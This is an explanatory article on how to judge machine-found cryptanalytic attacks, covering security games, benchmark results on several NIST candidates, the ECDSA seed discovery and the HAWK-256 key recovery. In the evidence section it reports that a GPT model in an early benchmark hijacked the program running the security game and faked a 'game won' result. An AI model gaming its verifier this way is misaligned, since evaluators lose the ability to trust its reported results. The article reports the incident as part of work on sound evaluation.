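# AI and cryptanalysis: how to tell whether a machine-found attack is genuine and how much it changes security estimates

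## Ciphers, attacks and how the cost of an attack is counted

Cryptography is the design of methods that keep data private and let people check where a message came from. Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks on the mathematical design of those methods. Until recently, a small community of human specialists did nearly all of it. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks found by its language model Claude Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects any system in use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The meaning of such results depends on the conventions cryptographers use to define an attack and count its cost, which are much older than language models.

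### Ciphers, hashes, signatures and key exchange

A block cipher scrambles a fixed-length block of data under a secret key, and anyone with the key can unscramble it. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same fingerprint. A digital signature scheme gives the signer a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Browsers use digital signatures to confirm that they have reached the genuine website. Key exchange lets two parties agree on a secret key over a network that others can read. Each party picks a random secret and sends the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both get the same key.

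AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a block cipher specified in *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It encrypts data in blocks of 128 bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1) and arranges each block as a four-by-four grid of bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows of the grid, mixes each column, and combines the grid with a round key derived from the main key. The last round leaves out the column mixing. AES-128, which has a 128-bit key, runs ten rounds, while the versions with 192-bit and 256-bit keys run twelve and fourteen. AES gets its strength from repeating rounds, since a single round hides very little. Cryptanalysts therefore test their techniques on reduced-round versions, and Anthropic's attack covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds.

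AES is a symmetric cipher, meaning both sides hold the same key. Signatures and key exchange belong to public-key cryptography, where half of the key is public. Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that designers of symmetric ciphers aim for messy structures that are quick to apply and hard to untangle. A public-key scheme needs a more orderly structure because it relies on a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a hidden shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and their orderly structure leaves more room for an attack that nobody has noticed yet.

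### What an attacker may do, and what counts as winning

An attack model specifies what the attacker can see and request. In the weakest model, the attacker sees only encrypted messages. A known-plaintext attacker also has the original text of some of them. A chosen-plaintext attacker can request the encryption of any input under a key it doesn't know, and a chosen-ciphertext attacker can request decryptions as well. Cryptographers assume a strong attacker to be cautious, because a cipher that withstands a strong attacker also withstands a weaker one. For ciphers like AES, they usually assume a chosen-plaintext attacker.

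Cryptographers make this exact with a security game, a formal contest between the attacker and a challenger who holds the secrets. Here is the chosen-plaintext key-recovery game for AES-128:

1. The challenger picks a 128-bit key K at random and keeps it hidden.
2. The attacker sends a block P of its choice. The challenger returns E_K(P), the encryption of P under K.
3. The attacker repeats the second step as often as the rules allow, choosing each new block in the light of the earlier answers.
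4. The attacker names a key K′ and wins if K′ = K.

A blind guess wins with probability 1 in 2^128, so even one win is convincing. Other games set an easier goal. In the chosen-plaintext indistinguishability game, the attacker submits two messages of equal length, the challenger encrypts one chosen at random, and the attacker has to tell which. Guessing wins half the time, so a single win isn't enough to show that an attack works. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a set of 191 tasks that test language models on cryptanalysis, therefore runs the game 20 times and requires at least 17 wins, which guessing achieves about once in a thousand tries. An attacker who wins this game has learned something about the messages but may still be far from recovering the key. Forging a signature without finding the signing key is also a break, but a different one from key recovery.

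### Exhaustive search and bits of security

Exhaustive key search works against every block cipher. The attacker takes a block whose encryption they know, tries each possible key, and keeps any key that gives the right output. With AES-128, a wrong key may match one block by accident, so the attacker checks any matching key against a second known block. On average, the search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. Any other attack is of interest only if it takes less work than this.

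How long it takes depends almost entirely on the length of the key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys. Suppose one machine tests a billion keys per second:

| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | about 17 million | 0.008 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 14 months |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 19 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 5.4 × 10^21 years |

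The 56-bit row corresponds to DES, the 1977 US standard that AES replaced. One machine would need 19 million years to search all 80-bit keys, but the search divides perfectly among machines, so a hundred million of them would need about ten weeks. For a 128-bit key, they would need about four thousand times the age of the universe.

Cryptographers express such figures as bits of security. NIST's *security strength*, a glossary entry that collects official definitions, gives a scheme S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations. One of those definitions adds that 80 bits are no longer enough. For a block cipher, the basic operation is usually one encryption. A 128-bit key gives 128 bits of security if exhaustive search is the best known attack. If someone finds an attack that needs 2^100 operations, the figure drops to 100. The figure depends on the best known attack,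 so it can fall suddenly even if the scheme hasn't changed. Exhaustive search is also a benchmark for schemes with no obvious key to search. Project Eleven's *NIST PQC Security Categories*, an appendix to a company report, describes how NIST ranks newer public-key schemes in five categories, the first of which requires an attack to be at least as hard as an exhaustive search for an AES-128 key.

### Data, time and memory

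An attack uses three resources, so a single number can't fully describe what it requires. Data is the quantity of inputs and outputs the attacker must collect, time is the number of operations, and memory is the storage. Exhaustive search takes a lot of time but almost no data or memory. Cleverer attacks usually take less time but need more data and memory.

The amount of data an attack needs can make it impractical, since the data has to come from the victim. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) gives the example of MISTY1, an internationally standardized cipher with 64-bit blocks. An attack recovers its key in 2^70 operations, which is feasible for a very rich attacker, but it requires the encryption of all 2^64 possible blocks under the same key. That is about 150 million terabytes of ciphertext. An attacker who had it could already decrypt any block by looking it up, without knowing the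 key.

An attack can look better than it is when its memory use is ignored. Aumasson compares exhaustive search on a 128-bit key with an imagined attack that takes 2^100 time and 2^99 units of memory. The attack is 2^28, or about 270 million, times faster than a search on one processor. But 2^28 processors searching in parallel would be just as fast, and they are far easier to imagine than 2^99 units of storage, which no one could build. Published operation counts also tend to leave out the time it takes to fetch a value from a random place in a huge memory, which is far longer than the time for simple arithmetic. These counts are useful for comparing similar attacks but much less useful for predicting how much money an attack would cost.

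### Practical and theoretical attacks

A practical attack needs little enough computation to run from start to finish. A theoretical attack beats exhaustive search, or the best attack known before it, but still needs too much computation to run. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a 2^90 attack on a scheme with a claimed security of 128 bits. The line between the two depends on the attacker's resources. For their harder targets, Fluri and colleagues treat anything beyond 2^60 operations as infeasible, whereas Aumasson counts a cipher as broken if an attack takes 2^80, because he thinks somebody could carry it out now or in the near future.

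A single extra round can make reduced-round AES impractical to attack. The best attacks that Fluri and colleagues list take roughly 2^16 operations on five rounds, 2^40 on six and 2^100 on seven. At a billion operations per second, these would take less than a thousandth of a second, about eighteen minutes and tens of trillions of years. The security margin is the gap between the strongest version of a cipher that cryptographers can attack and the version in use.

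The resources an attack needs also determine how it can be checked. With a practical attack, a sceptic can pick a fresh key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key. A theoretical attack can't be run in full, so someone has to check the written argument.

### A flaw in the design or a bug in the program

Cryptography fails in practice for many reasons unrelated to mathematics. Before its two attacks of July 2026, Anthropic had used Claude to find vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, caused by programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms. A programmer can fix such a bug, and other programs that use the same algorithm may never have had it, whereas a flaw in the algorithm's design affects every correct implementation.

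Fluri and colleagues report some breaks that affect only a program's code and others that affect the design itself. In the code submitted for the hash function Twister, a confusion between bits and words made the program skip parts of the message. The specification does not call for this, so the break applies to that code and not to the design. SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and also protects them from tampering, had a flaw in its design. When the message and its accompanying data are both empty, the 128-bit version skips a scrambling step at the start, which lets an attacker recover the key with two well-chosen requests. Even a correct implementation has this weakness. The encryption scheme LIMA falls in between. Its specification does not require programs to reject non-standard ways of writing the same ciphertext, so a program can follow the specification exactly and still be insecure.

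### Lattices and the quantum threat

A lattice is a regular grid of points, made of all the whole-number combinations of a few starting vectors. In two dimensions it is easy to find the grid point closest to the origin, but in several hundred, starting from badly chosen vectors, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to do it. ML-KEM, the US key-exchange standard of 2024, relies on this difficulty through a problem called learning with errors. Its public key contains a matrix A and a vector t = As + e, where s is secret, e is a small random error, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 3329. Ordinary algebra would recover s from A and t if there were no error, but adding e turns the task into a hard lattice problem. Lattice schemes are replacing RSA and elliptic curves, the older basis of public-key cryptography, because a large enough quantum computer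 would break both, and an eavesdropper can store today's traffic and decrypt it once such a computer exists. Lattice schemes are fast but require more data to be sent. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) gives the size of one key exchange as 2,272 bytes with ML-KEM and 64 with a modern elliptic-curve scheme. To limit key size, designers use structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. A structured form of learning with errors underlies both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the companion standard for signatures (Wen and Zheng, 2026). Designers chose lattices because no efficient quantum attack on them was known, and in 2026 a quantum algorithm aimed at structured lattices appeared.

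### Competitions that invite attacks

No one can prove outright that a practical cipher is secure, and a designer's failure to break their own scheme is weak evidence that others will fail. NIST has therefore held open competitions. It called for AES candidates in 1997 and in 2000 chose Rijndael from fifteen candidates from around the world. Similar efforts later produced standards for hashing, for small devices and for post-quantum cryptography.

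According to NIST (2016), a competition begins with a public discussion of requirements, after which NIST publishes its criteria and a call for submissions. Researchers anywhere may enter a design or attack someone else's. After each round, NIST names the candidates that go forward and publishes its reasons. As the field shrinks, attackers concentrate on the designs most likely to matter. NIST also asks for security proofs where they exist, though a proof holds only under its assumptions and for the attack model it covers. Competitions are slow and expensive, and NIST considers them most worthwhile when a design needs a lot of new cryptanalysis. In the current contest for additional signature schemes, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* announced the field after 18 months of evaluation and expected about two more years of review. HAWK was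 one of the nine until its designers withdrew it in July 2026, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026).

Surviving these attacks is good evidence of a design's strength, in proportion to the effort that went into them, but it doesn't guarantee security. The key-exchange candidate SIKE had reached the fourth round of the post-quantum process when researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. Designs that drop out early often receive little further study, so some may remain unbroken only because few people have tried to break them.

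### Proof checkers, agents and scaffolds

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and established results. Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the claim that people care about, and judging that often takes a human expert, as Green writes on Cryptography Engineering.

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps using tools. It might read papers, write a program, run it and choose the next step based on the output. The scaffold is the software around the model that assigns tasks and runs its experiments. In the AES work, an Anthropic researcher built a scaffold that let Claude propose hypotheses and test them by computation.

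## The separate claims inside "an AI found an attack"

The sentence "an AI found an attack" contains five claims: that the attack works, that it needs only the resources its finders state, that it is new, that it breaks the scheme's design, and that the AI found it. Each needs its own evidence, because each can be false while others are true.

### Evidence for each claim

A run against fresh secrets shows that a practical attack works, as long as the attacker can't tamper with the test. That condition matters with AI agents. In an early version of CryptanalysisBench, Fluri and colleagues caught a GPT model taking over the program that ran the security game and setting up a fake copy that reported "game won", which the verifier accepted. The model came up with the trick, and it took little effort, but it broke no cryptography.

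A claim about the resources an attack needs is supported by a measured run or, for a theoretical attack, by a count of data, time and memory that other people can recompute. A valid attack can still need too many resources. On the signature scheme MQDSS, Claude Mythos 5 first found a valid attack that needed 45 hours of processor time, when the rules allowed eight processors for two hours, or 16 hours in total. With a longer time limit, it found another valid attack that finished almost instantly, well within the original limit.

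Novelty is hard to support because someone has to search the literature and find no earlier version of the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 broke the encryption scheme RLCE-KEM in about 100 minutes, writing the whole program itself. The attack exploits the scheme's design and recovers the key, but Couvreur, Lequesne and Tillich had published it in 2019, and the model recognised the scheme and named their method.

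To show that an attack breaks the design, someone has to compare the attacked program with the specification. In the encryption scheme EMBLEM, a routine in the submitted code returned a value that nobody had set, which filled part of the public key with zeros. The attack works on that code and takes little computation, but it fails against a program that follows the specification.

The evidence for what the machine contributed is the log of its work and the prompts people gave it. In one experiment, Fluri and colleagues put the published attack on the hash function EnRUPT in Opus 4.8's working folder. The model searched for a collision, failed, and copied the paper's worked example, which was a valid collision. People can also contribute by steering the model. In the prompts Anthropic published from its AES work, researchers suggested seven-round AES-128, refused to change targets, and pressed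 the model for something worth publishing. Those prompts don't affect whether the attack is correct, but they do affect how much credit the model deserves.

### Sorting the breaks by where the weakness lies

Fluri and colleagues also tested models on schemes with no known practical break, along with a few whose known attacks were slow. They sorted the wins into four categories. Across five models, 14 schemes fell at full strength:

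| Where the weakness lies | Full-strength breaks | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| In the design | 2 | SpoC, KINDI |
| In a gap in the specification, which allows an insecure program | 2 | LIMA, DAGS |
| In reference code that contradicts a clear specification | 10 | Blender, COMET, Ding, EMBLEM, HiMQ-3, LAKE, LOCKER, pqNTRUSign, Ramstake, Twister |
| In the scaling down, which adds a weakness the original lacks | 0, by definition | none |

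All 14 attack scripts won their security games against fresh secrets, so the automatic check could not distinguish flawed designs from incomplete specifications or defects in the code. People had to read the specifications and the code to tell them apart. Only two of the schemes had flawed designs, or four if incomplete specifications are counted, so a report that AI broke 14 cryptographic schemes would probably lead people to overestimate the number of flawed designs. When Mythos 5 had sixteen hours per task instead of two, it broke nine more schemes at full strength, mostly through defects in the code.

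The scaling category exists because researchers shrink strong schemes to give models a target they might break, and the shrinking can go wrong. In a reduced version of the hash function Twister, the scaling script cut short the loop that feeds in the message, so the later words never affected the fingerprint, and anyone could change them to get a collision. An attack on AES with fewer rounds is different because it exploits the cipher's real structure, even though it may not extend to the full cipher. Each model had eight or nine wins that came only from faulty scaling, mostly on the easiest versions.

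### SpoC: two requests and a step backwards

SpoC, a candidate in NIST's competition for cryptography on small devices, attaches a short value called a tag to each encrypted message to detect tampering. The 128-bit version loads the key and a nonce, a number that should differ for every message, into a 256-bit state. It then scrambles the state with a permutation, a fixed, keyless procedure that anyone can run forwards or backwards. Security depends on the attacker never seeing the whole state at once.

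The attack gets hold of the whole state as follows:

1. The attacker requests the encryption of an empty message with no accompanying data. For this input SpoC-128 skips its initial permutation, so the tag comes from a state that has gone through only one permutation. The tag reveals half of that state.
2. The attacker requests the encryption of a single block whose contents they know, choosing the nonces so that both requests send the same state into the permutation. SpoC encrypts the block by combining it with the other half of the scrambled state. Since the attacker knows the block, they can remove it and read that half.
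3. The attacker puts the two halves together and runs the permutation backwards. The result is the starting state, which contains the key.

The attack exploits how the design uses the permutation, so a stronger permutation would not help. The designers' specification, *SpoC*, lists among the scheme's features control bits that avoid an extra permutation call when data blocks are empty or partial. Saving a call is attractive on a tiny device, but SpoC-128 needed an extra call when the input was empty.

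The attack on SpoC holds up well on all five claims. The script recovers fresh keys, and the attack needs only two requests and a trivial computation. The weakness is in the unmodified design. Earlier work includes *Cryptanalysis of SpoC*, in which Kraleva, Posteuca and Rijmen (2020) forged tags using patterns in shortened versions of the permutation and recovered keys only for the smaller SpoC-64. Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier publication of the two-request attack. Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 arrived at the same two requests independently. Both were told that an efficient break existed, although nobody knew of one for SpoC. This gave them a reason to keep trying but no clue about where to look.

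### KINDI and the false lemma

KINDI is a key encapsulation mechanism, in which the sender uses the receiver's public key to wrap a fresh secret key inside a ciphertext. Its designers claimed it was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks.

The usual defence against such attackers is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transformation. After decrypting, the receiver encrypts the result again and compares it with the ciphertext that arrived. If someone has altered the ciphertext, the two don't match and the receiver rejects it. KINDI's designers left this step out to save the time the extra encryption takes. To justify the omission, they offered a lemma (a smaller result used within a larger proof) that only one ciphertext can decrypt to any given wrapped key. If that were true, an attacker could not alter a ciphertext and still have the receiver unwrap the same key.

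The lemma is false because some small changes to a ciphertext leave the wrapped key unchanged. Mythos 5 found this flaw and used it to build a reaction attack, in which the attacker makes many small changes and observes which ones the receiver tolerates. The pattern depends on the secret key, so each response leaks a little information about it, and with enough responses the attacker can work out the secret key.

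The error in the proof and the attack are separate findings. A false lemma removes the reason for believing that a scheme is secure, but the scheme might still be secure. The key recovery shows that KINDI is not. The result is only partly new, because cryptographers have known for decades that skipping the re-encryption check is risky. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had previously published that this particular justification for skipping it fails.

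### LIMA and DAGS: what the specification left open

LIMA, another lattice-based encryption scheme, performs the re-encryption check, but all five models still attacked it successfully because its specification lets programs accept non-standard ways of writing a ciphertext. Suppose a scheme keeps only remainders after division by 17. Then 5 and 22 stand for the same value, and a strict program would reject 22.

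In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker may request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. So the attacker rewrites one number in the challenge, as in changing 5 to 22 when working modulo 17, and submits the result. The bytes differ, so the request is allowed, but the value is the same, so the ciphertext passes the re-encryption check and the attacker gets the message back. This attack doesn't make the lattice problem underlying LIMA any easier.

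DAGS has a similar gap. Its design calls for three random oracles, idealised functions that give unpredictable and unrelated outputs. In practice, all three use the same hash function. A designer can keep their outputs unrelated by adding a different label to each one's input, which is called domain separation, but the specification doesn't call for this. A program that follows the specification exactly can therefore feed the same seed to the hash function for different purposes and leak what the design was supposed to hide. DAGS was also one of the few schemes in this group that already had a known practical attack, although a slow one.

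Some programmers would have added both precautions without being told, and their versions would resist these attacks. But a standard exists partly so that security doesn't depend on each programmer remembering such things. Fluri and colleagues therefore count specification gaps, along with design flaws, as findings about the scheme. They treat code bugs and scaling faults as findings about one particular artifact.

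### A discovery that was not an attack

In October 2026 a Claude model answered an old question about the origin of the elliptic curves behind ECDSA, a widely used signature standard. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a number called a seed for each curve, and a hash of the seed fixed one of the curve's coefficients. NIST published the seeds in 2000 without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

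The accepted story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, hashed a joke sentence about deserving a raise and then forgot the wording. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* (2023), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the missing inputs, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

The seeds came from a random number generator, not from such a sentence. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked an internal model how the seeds had been produced, without giving it hints. The model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s generator and compared 34 combinations with the published values. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero. This pattern is typical of a generator called lrand48 and had a 1 in 5,810 probability of occurring by chance. The model reconstructed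 the generator's internal state from the available bits, using a lattice method for the curves where fewer bits survived. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The ten start times it recovered all fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

The answer could be checked without trusting the model. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the procedure, which starts the generator with a timestamp, takes 20 bytes at a time, and tests whether each group gives a valid curve. Starting from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, candidate number 1,842 is exactly the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2^26 seconds, and every seed on Valsorda's list appears among the first 2^13 candidates, so the procedure could have produced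 at most about 2^39 seeds. A random 160-bit number would match one of them with probability about 1 in 2^121, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation.

news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reported that the NSA always published the first candidate that gave a valid curve, but Valsorda's list contradicts this. Candidate 876 in the P-256 run was also valid but was never published. About half of the valid candidates are missing in this way, and Valsorda found no good explanation.

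The discovery is correct and new, and a machine did much of the work, but it is not an attack. The seeds were already public, and knowing where they came from doesn't help anyone forge a signature or recover a signing key. The model used a technique from cryptanalysis to recover the generator's state, but the generator was a general-purpose one, not designed for secrecy.

If anything, the result makes the curves easier to trust. One proposed way of planting a weakness needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that an NSA employee who could pick any second in 1997–98 and any of the first 16 valid candidates would have had barely 30 bits. TechRadar's *Is it suspicious that such an obvious thing wasn't discovered* presented the finding as code-breaking and reported that Claude had determined the curves have no weaknesses. The evidence supports only the narrower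 claim that the NSA had far too little choice to carry out that scheme. An undiscovered weakness in these curves, or in elliptic curves generally, would be just as possible as before.

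## Attacks that can be checked by running them: the HAWK key recovery

Anyone with enough computing power can check a practical attack by running it on a fresh key. For a signature scheme, they give the attack program only the public key, sign a message with the key it returns, and run the ordinary verification routine against the original public key. If the signature passes, the attack has worked, and the tester doesn't need to understand the mathematics to confirm it.

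The keys must be new, because a program could contain stored answers to old ones, and the code must be public so that others can run it. Running the attack can then replace weeks of reading. Anthropic found its HAWK attack much easier to verify than its AES attack, which took two researchers nearly a month to check. It also cites a successful run as its reason for trusting a later attack on a shortened version of the cipher LEA.

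Trying to run an attack can also show that it doesn't work. In June 2026 another team proposed a far faster attack on HAWK that depended on several unproved assumptions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes trying to implement it with help from AI models and tracing its failure to one of those assumptions.

### A grid in disguise

HAWK's designers published the scheme in 2022, and in May 2026 it became the only lattice scheme among the nine signature candidates in NIST's third round. Its signatures are 555 bytes long, and it uses only integer arithmetic. According to Saarinen, NIST cited strong performance and integer arithmetic as reasons for keeping HAWK, and asked for more study of the underlying mathematical problem.

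That problem, which cryptographers call the lattice isomorphism problem, is to match a disguised lattice to the familiar original. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* explains that HAWK starts from a highly structured lattice and hides it, while other schemes rely on random structures. HAWK's lattice is the simplest one, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates.

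A two-dimensional example shows how the disguise works. Whole-number combinations of the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) reach every point on the square grid. Let B be the matrix with these vectors as its columns. The public key is Q = BᵀB, which records the squared lengths of the two vectors, 5 and 2, and their inner product, 3. Someone who sees Q knows how long the vectors are and the angle between them, but not where they lie on the grid. An attacker has to find any matrix B′ with B′ᵀB′ = Q. The vectors (1, 2) and (1, 1) would do, because they are the original pair reflected in the line y = x. In HAWK, any such B′ is an equivalent key, which an attacker can use to sign as well as with the original.

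In two dimensions, trial and error solves this quickly. In HAWK, B is a two-by-two matrix with determinant 1. Each of its four entries is a polynomial in ζ with n whole-number coefficients, where ζ^n = −1. The hidden grid has 2n dimensions, and each version of HAWK is named after its value of n. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 are meant for use, while HAWK-256 is a smaller version that the designers offered as a target for cryptanalysts.

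The best earlier attack used BKZ, a standard algorithm that improves a poor set of starting vectors one block at a time. Within each block, it solves the shortest vector problem, which means finding the nonzero lattice point closest to the origin. The computation required grows exponentially with the block size. HAWK's designers estimated that an attacker would need block sizes of 211, 452 and 940 for the three versions, so an attack that halved these sizes would remove about half the bits of security.

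### What one more symmetry would do

A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, moves every lattice point to a lattice point and leaves all lengths unchanged. The ordinary grid has an enormous number of symmetries, because reordering its coordinates and flipping their signs in any combination gives the same grid. Someone who knows how the grid was disguised can write down all of these symmetries, but cryptographers knew how to compute only a few from the public key alone.

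HAWK's security argument against forgery relied on the assumption that an attacker who had seen many short vectors could not produce a new one. In 2024 Luo and colleagues found a symmetry that anyone can compute from the public key, and applying it to an old short vector immediately gives a new one. HAWK's team amended the assumption so that vectors obtained this way no longer counted as new. This left open what would happen if someone found another symmetry.

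In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), van Gent and Pulles showed that one more symmetry would make key recovery much easier. In the simplest case, applying the symmetry twice returns every point to where it started. The points it leaves in place form a smaller lattice, and so do the points it sends to their negatives. The dimensions of these two lattices add up to the dimension of the whole, so at least one of them has at most half that dimension. On the square grid, for example, swapping the coordinates fixes the multiples of (1, 1) and negates the multiples of (1, −1), so both smaller lattices are one-dimensional.

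Van Gent and Pulles proved that any symmetry beyond the known ones leads to a lattice of at most half the dimension containing a vector no longer than √2, and that an attacker can use such a vector to recover the key in polynomial time. Their estimate of the time needed to find the vector was heuristic. Under the usual assumptions about BKZ, the attacker would need blocks about half as large as before and roughly the square root of the old running time, which halves the number of security bits.

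They had no such symmetry and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. They took the theorem as evidence that symmetries are hard to find, since finding one would make an apparently hard problem much easier. But they acknowledged that the problem might be easier than people assumed, and a year later it turned out to be. Pulles was one of HAWK's designers, so part of the team knew what an attacker would have to look for.

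### The three steps of the attack

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, a July 2026 paper by two Anthropic researchers, Straznickas and Weis, presents the missing symmetry. The work took about 60 hours, and Claude did most of it. The paper starts from a simple operation, τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ and so flips the sign of every coefficient attached to an odd power of ζ. Flipping signs doesn't change lengths, so τ is a symmetry of the undisguised grid.

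To use it on the disguised lattice, one would remove the disguise, flip the signs and put the disguise back. In symbols, a point x goes to B⁻¹τ(Bx), which equals Vτ(x), where V = B⁻¹τ(B). Anyone can compute τ(x), so V is all the attacker lacks. V is made from the secret key, but the attack finds it without knowing that key:

1. **Build a lattice that contains V.** V is a two-by-two matrix of polynomials, so it has 4n unknown coefficients. Applying τ to V gives the inverse of V. Because V has determinant 1, its inverse comes from swapping two entries and changing the signs of the others, which turns this condition into simple linear equations. A further set of linear equations links V to Q and τ(Q), both of which are public. The whole-number solutions to all these equations form a lattice of only n dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors, whatever the key.

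2. **Find the shortest vectors.** Apart from its scale, this lattice is a disguised grid with spacing 1 in n/2 + 1 directions and spacing √2 in the other n/2 − 1. An algorithm by Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, can find the hidden axes of a plain grid with a solver for the shortest vector problem that works in about half the grid's dimensions. Straznickas and Weis run the same algorithm on the unevenly spaced grid, where the solver never has to handle more than n/2 + 1 dimensions. Ducas's argument that the algorithm always makes progress fails for this shape, so they supply a new one.

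3. **Turn V into a key.** The lattice has n + 2 shortest vectors, and only V and −V lead to the key. Arithmetic modulo 2 picks them out. It ignores signs, so there τ(B) is the same as B, and V becomes the identity matrix. None of the other shortest vectors does. With V in hand, the attacker has the extra symmetry that van Gent and Pulles needed. The points it leaves fixed form a plain grid of n dimensions, again in disguise. Another run of Ducas's algorithm finds the shortest vectors of this grid, and a suitable pair of them gives an equivalent signing key.

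For HAWK-512, the solver now works in 257 dimensions, where the older attack needed blocks of 452.

Saarinen notes that HAWK's team already knew most of the attack's ingredients, and van Gent told Leiden University that, in hindsight, only one modest step had been missing. That step was the first in the list. Straznickas and Weis know of no earlier attack on this family of problems that used a sign flip like τ. Earlier attacks used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. In the same construction, conjugation gives a lattice of dimension 3n/2 instead of n, which removes most of the advantage.

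### The theorem and the program

Straznickas and Weis prove that the attack works for every HAWK key when n is a power of two and at least 4. Their algorithm is deterministic, and the number of solver calls grows only polynomially with n. Van Gent and Pulles had only a general description of the smaller lattice and relied on a heuristic step. The proof establishes the lattice's exact shape, which removes that step. It doesn't establish how long each solver call takes, which is estimated with a cost model.

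The program they released uses a faster method that they haven't proved will always succeed. For HAWK-256, it first runs BKZ with block size 44. It then runs a sieve, which combines a huge number of lattice vectors to get shorter ones. The sieve went up to 118 dimensions, fewer than the 129 in the theorem, and returned two of the 258 shortest vectors. Two are enough because together they define a 128-dimensional lattice in which V and −V are the only shortest vectors. The program then recovers the key by working through a series of smaller HAWK problems, each half the size of the one before.

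These shortcuts don't weaken the evidence that a particular run succeeded, because the final signature can be verified. Straznickas and Weis attacked two public keys made by HAWK's reference key generator, and every attempt succeeded. They attacked one of the keys twice and got two different but equivalent secret keys, both of which passed the reference program's sign-and-verify check. Although they tested only two keys, the length of V is the same for all keys, so there is little reason to suspect that these two were unusually weak.

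Each recovery took a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as three hours and 42 minutes, or about 355 hours on a single core. The program can also generate new HAWK-256 keys and attack them, but it rejects every other version of HAWK. It returns a 592-byte signing key, which is enough to forge signatures, but doesn't recover the 96-byte seed from which the owner's key was generated.

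The same code also recovered keys from smaller imitations of HAWK. It took 0.7 seconds on one core with n = 16 and 8.6 minutes with n = 128. A separate script used random keys with n up to 32 to check exactly the paper's statements about the lattice, including the number of shortest vectors. This check would probably have exposed an algebraic mistake in the first step.

### From the small version to the large ones

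Anthropic's announcement and the paper give these costs for recovering a key:

| Version | Earlier best attack | New attack | Evidence for the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | Estimate, with complete runs on two keys |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | Proved number of solver calls, estimated cost per call |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | Proved number of solver calls, estimated cost per call |

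The HAWK-256 row uses a different unit from the other two. Its 2^38 is a simplified count of the work in one call to the solver. On the same count, the earlier attack takes 2^62 according to the paper, compared with 2^64 in the announcement. The figures for the larger versions count logic gates, the elementary operations of a circuit, over the whole attack. For HAWK-256, the new attack reduces one solver call from 2^74 gates to 2^52.

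The attack took far more computing time than the simplified count would imply. A single core doing a billion simple operations per second would finish 2^38 of them in under five minutes, but the attack took about 355 core-hours, so each unit in the count stands for several thousand simple operations. If the ratio between the paper's figures is right, the earlier attack would have taken about 7,000 years on the same server.

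Anthropic described the attack as effectively cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but the estimate for HAWK-512 falls only from 2^150 gates to 2^108, mostly because the two totals assume different numbers of calls to the solver. One call now takes 2^86 gates instead of 2^141. HAWK's designers had cautiously assumed that an attacker would need only 2^9 calls, while the new proof allows for almost 2^22. A real attacker would probably need far fewer than 2^22. Using the designers' own way of estimating, Straznickas and Weis arrive at about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^146.5 for HAWK-1024, both close to half the original number of bits. These lower figures depend on heuristic assumptions about BKZ, so the table gives the more cautious ones.

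Nobody has run the attack on the larger versions. The theorem covers them, so the reduction to a smaller problem still holds, but estimates of the computation needed to solve that problem in 257 or 513 dimensions are extrapolations. The gate counts ignore memory access for both the old and new attacks, so the size of the improvement is more reliable than either total. Scaling up the HAWK-256 run by the gate counts for a single call gives a very rough estimate of about seven million years for HAWK-512 on the same server. The security estimate for HAWK-512 has fallen substantially, but no one can forge its signatures with this attack today.

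### Why the attack doesn't reach Falcon

Falcon is a lattice signature scheme that NIST has chosen to standardise, and many people saw HAWK as its successor. Falcon uses the same kind of polynomials as HAWK, so the sign flip τ exists there too, but the attack fails against Falcon for two independent reasons.

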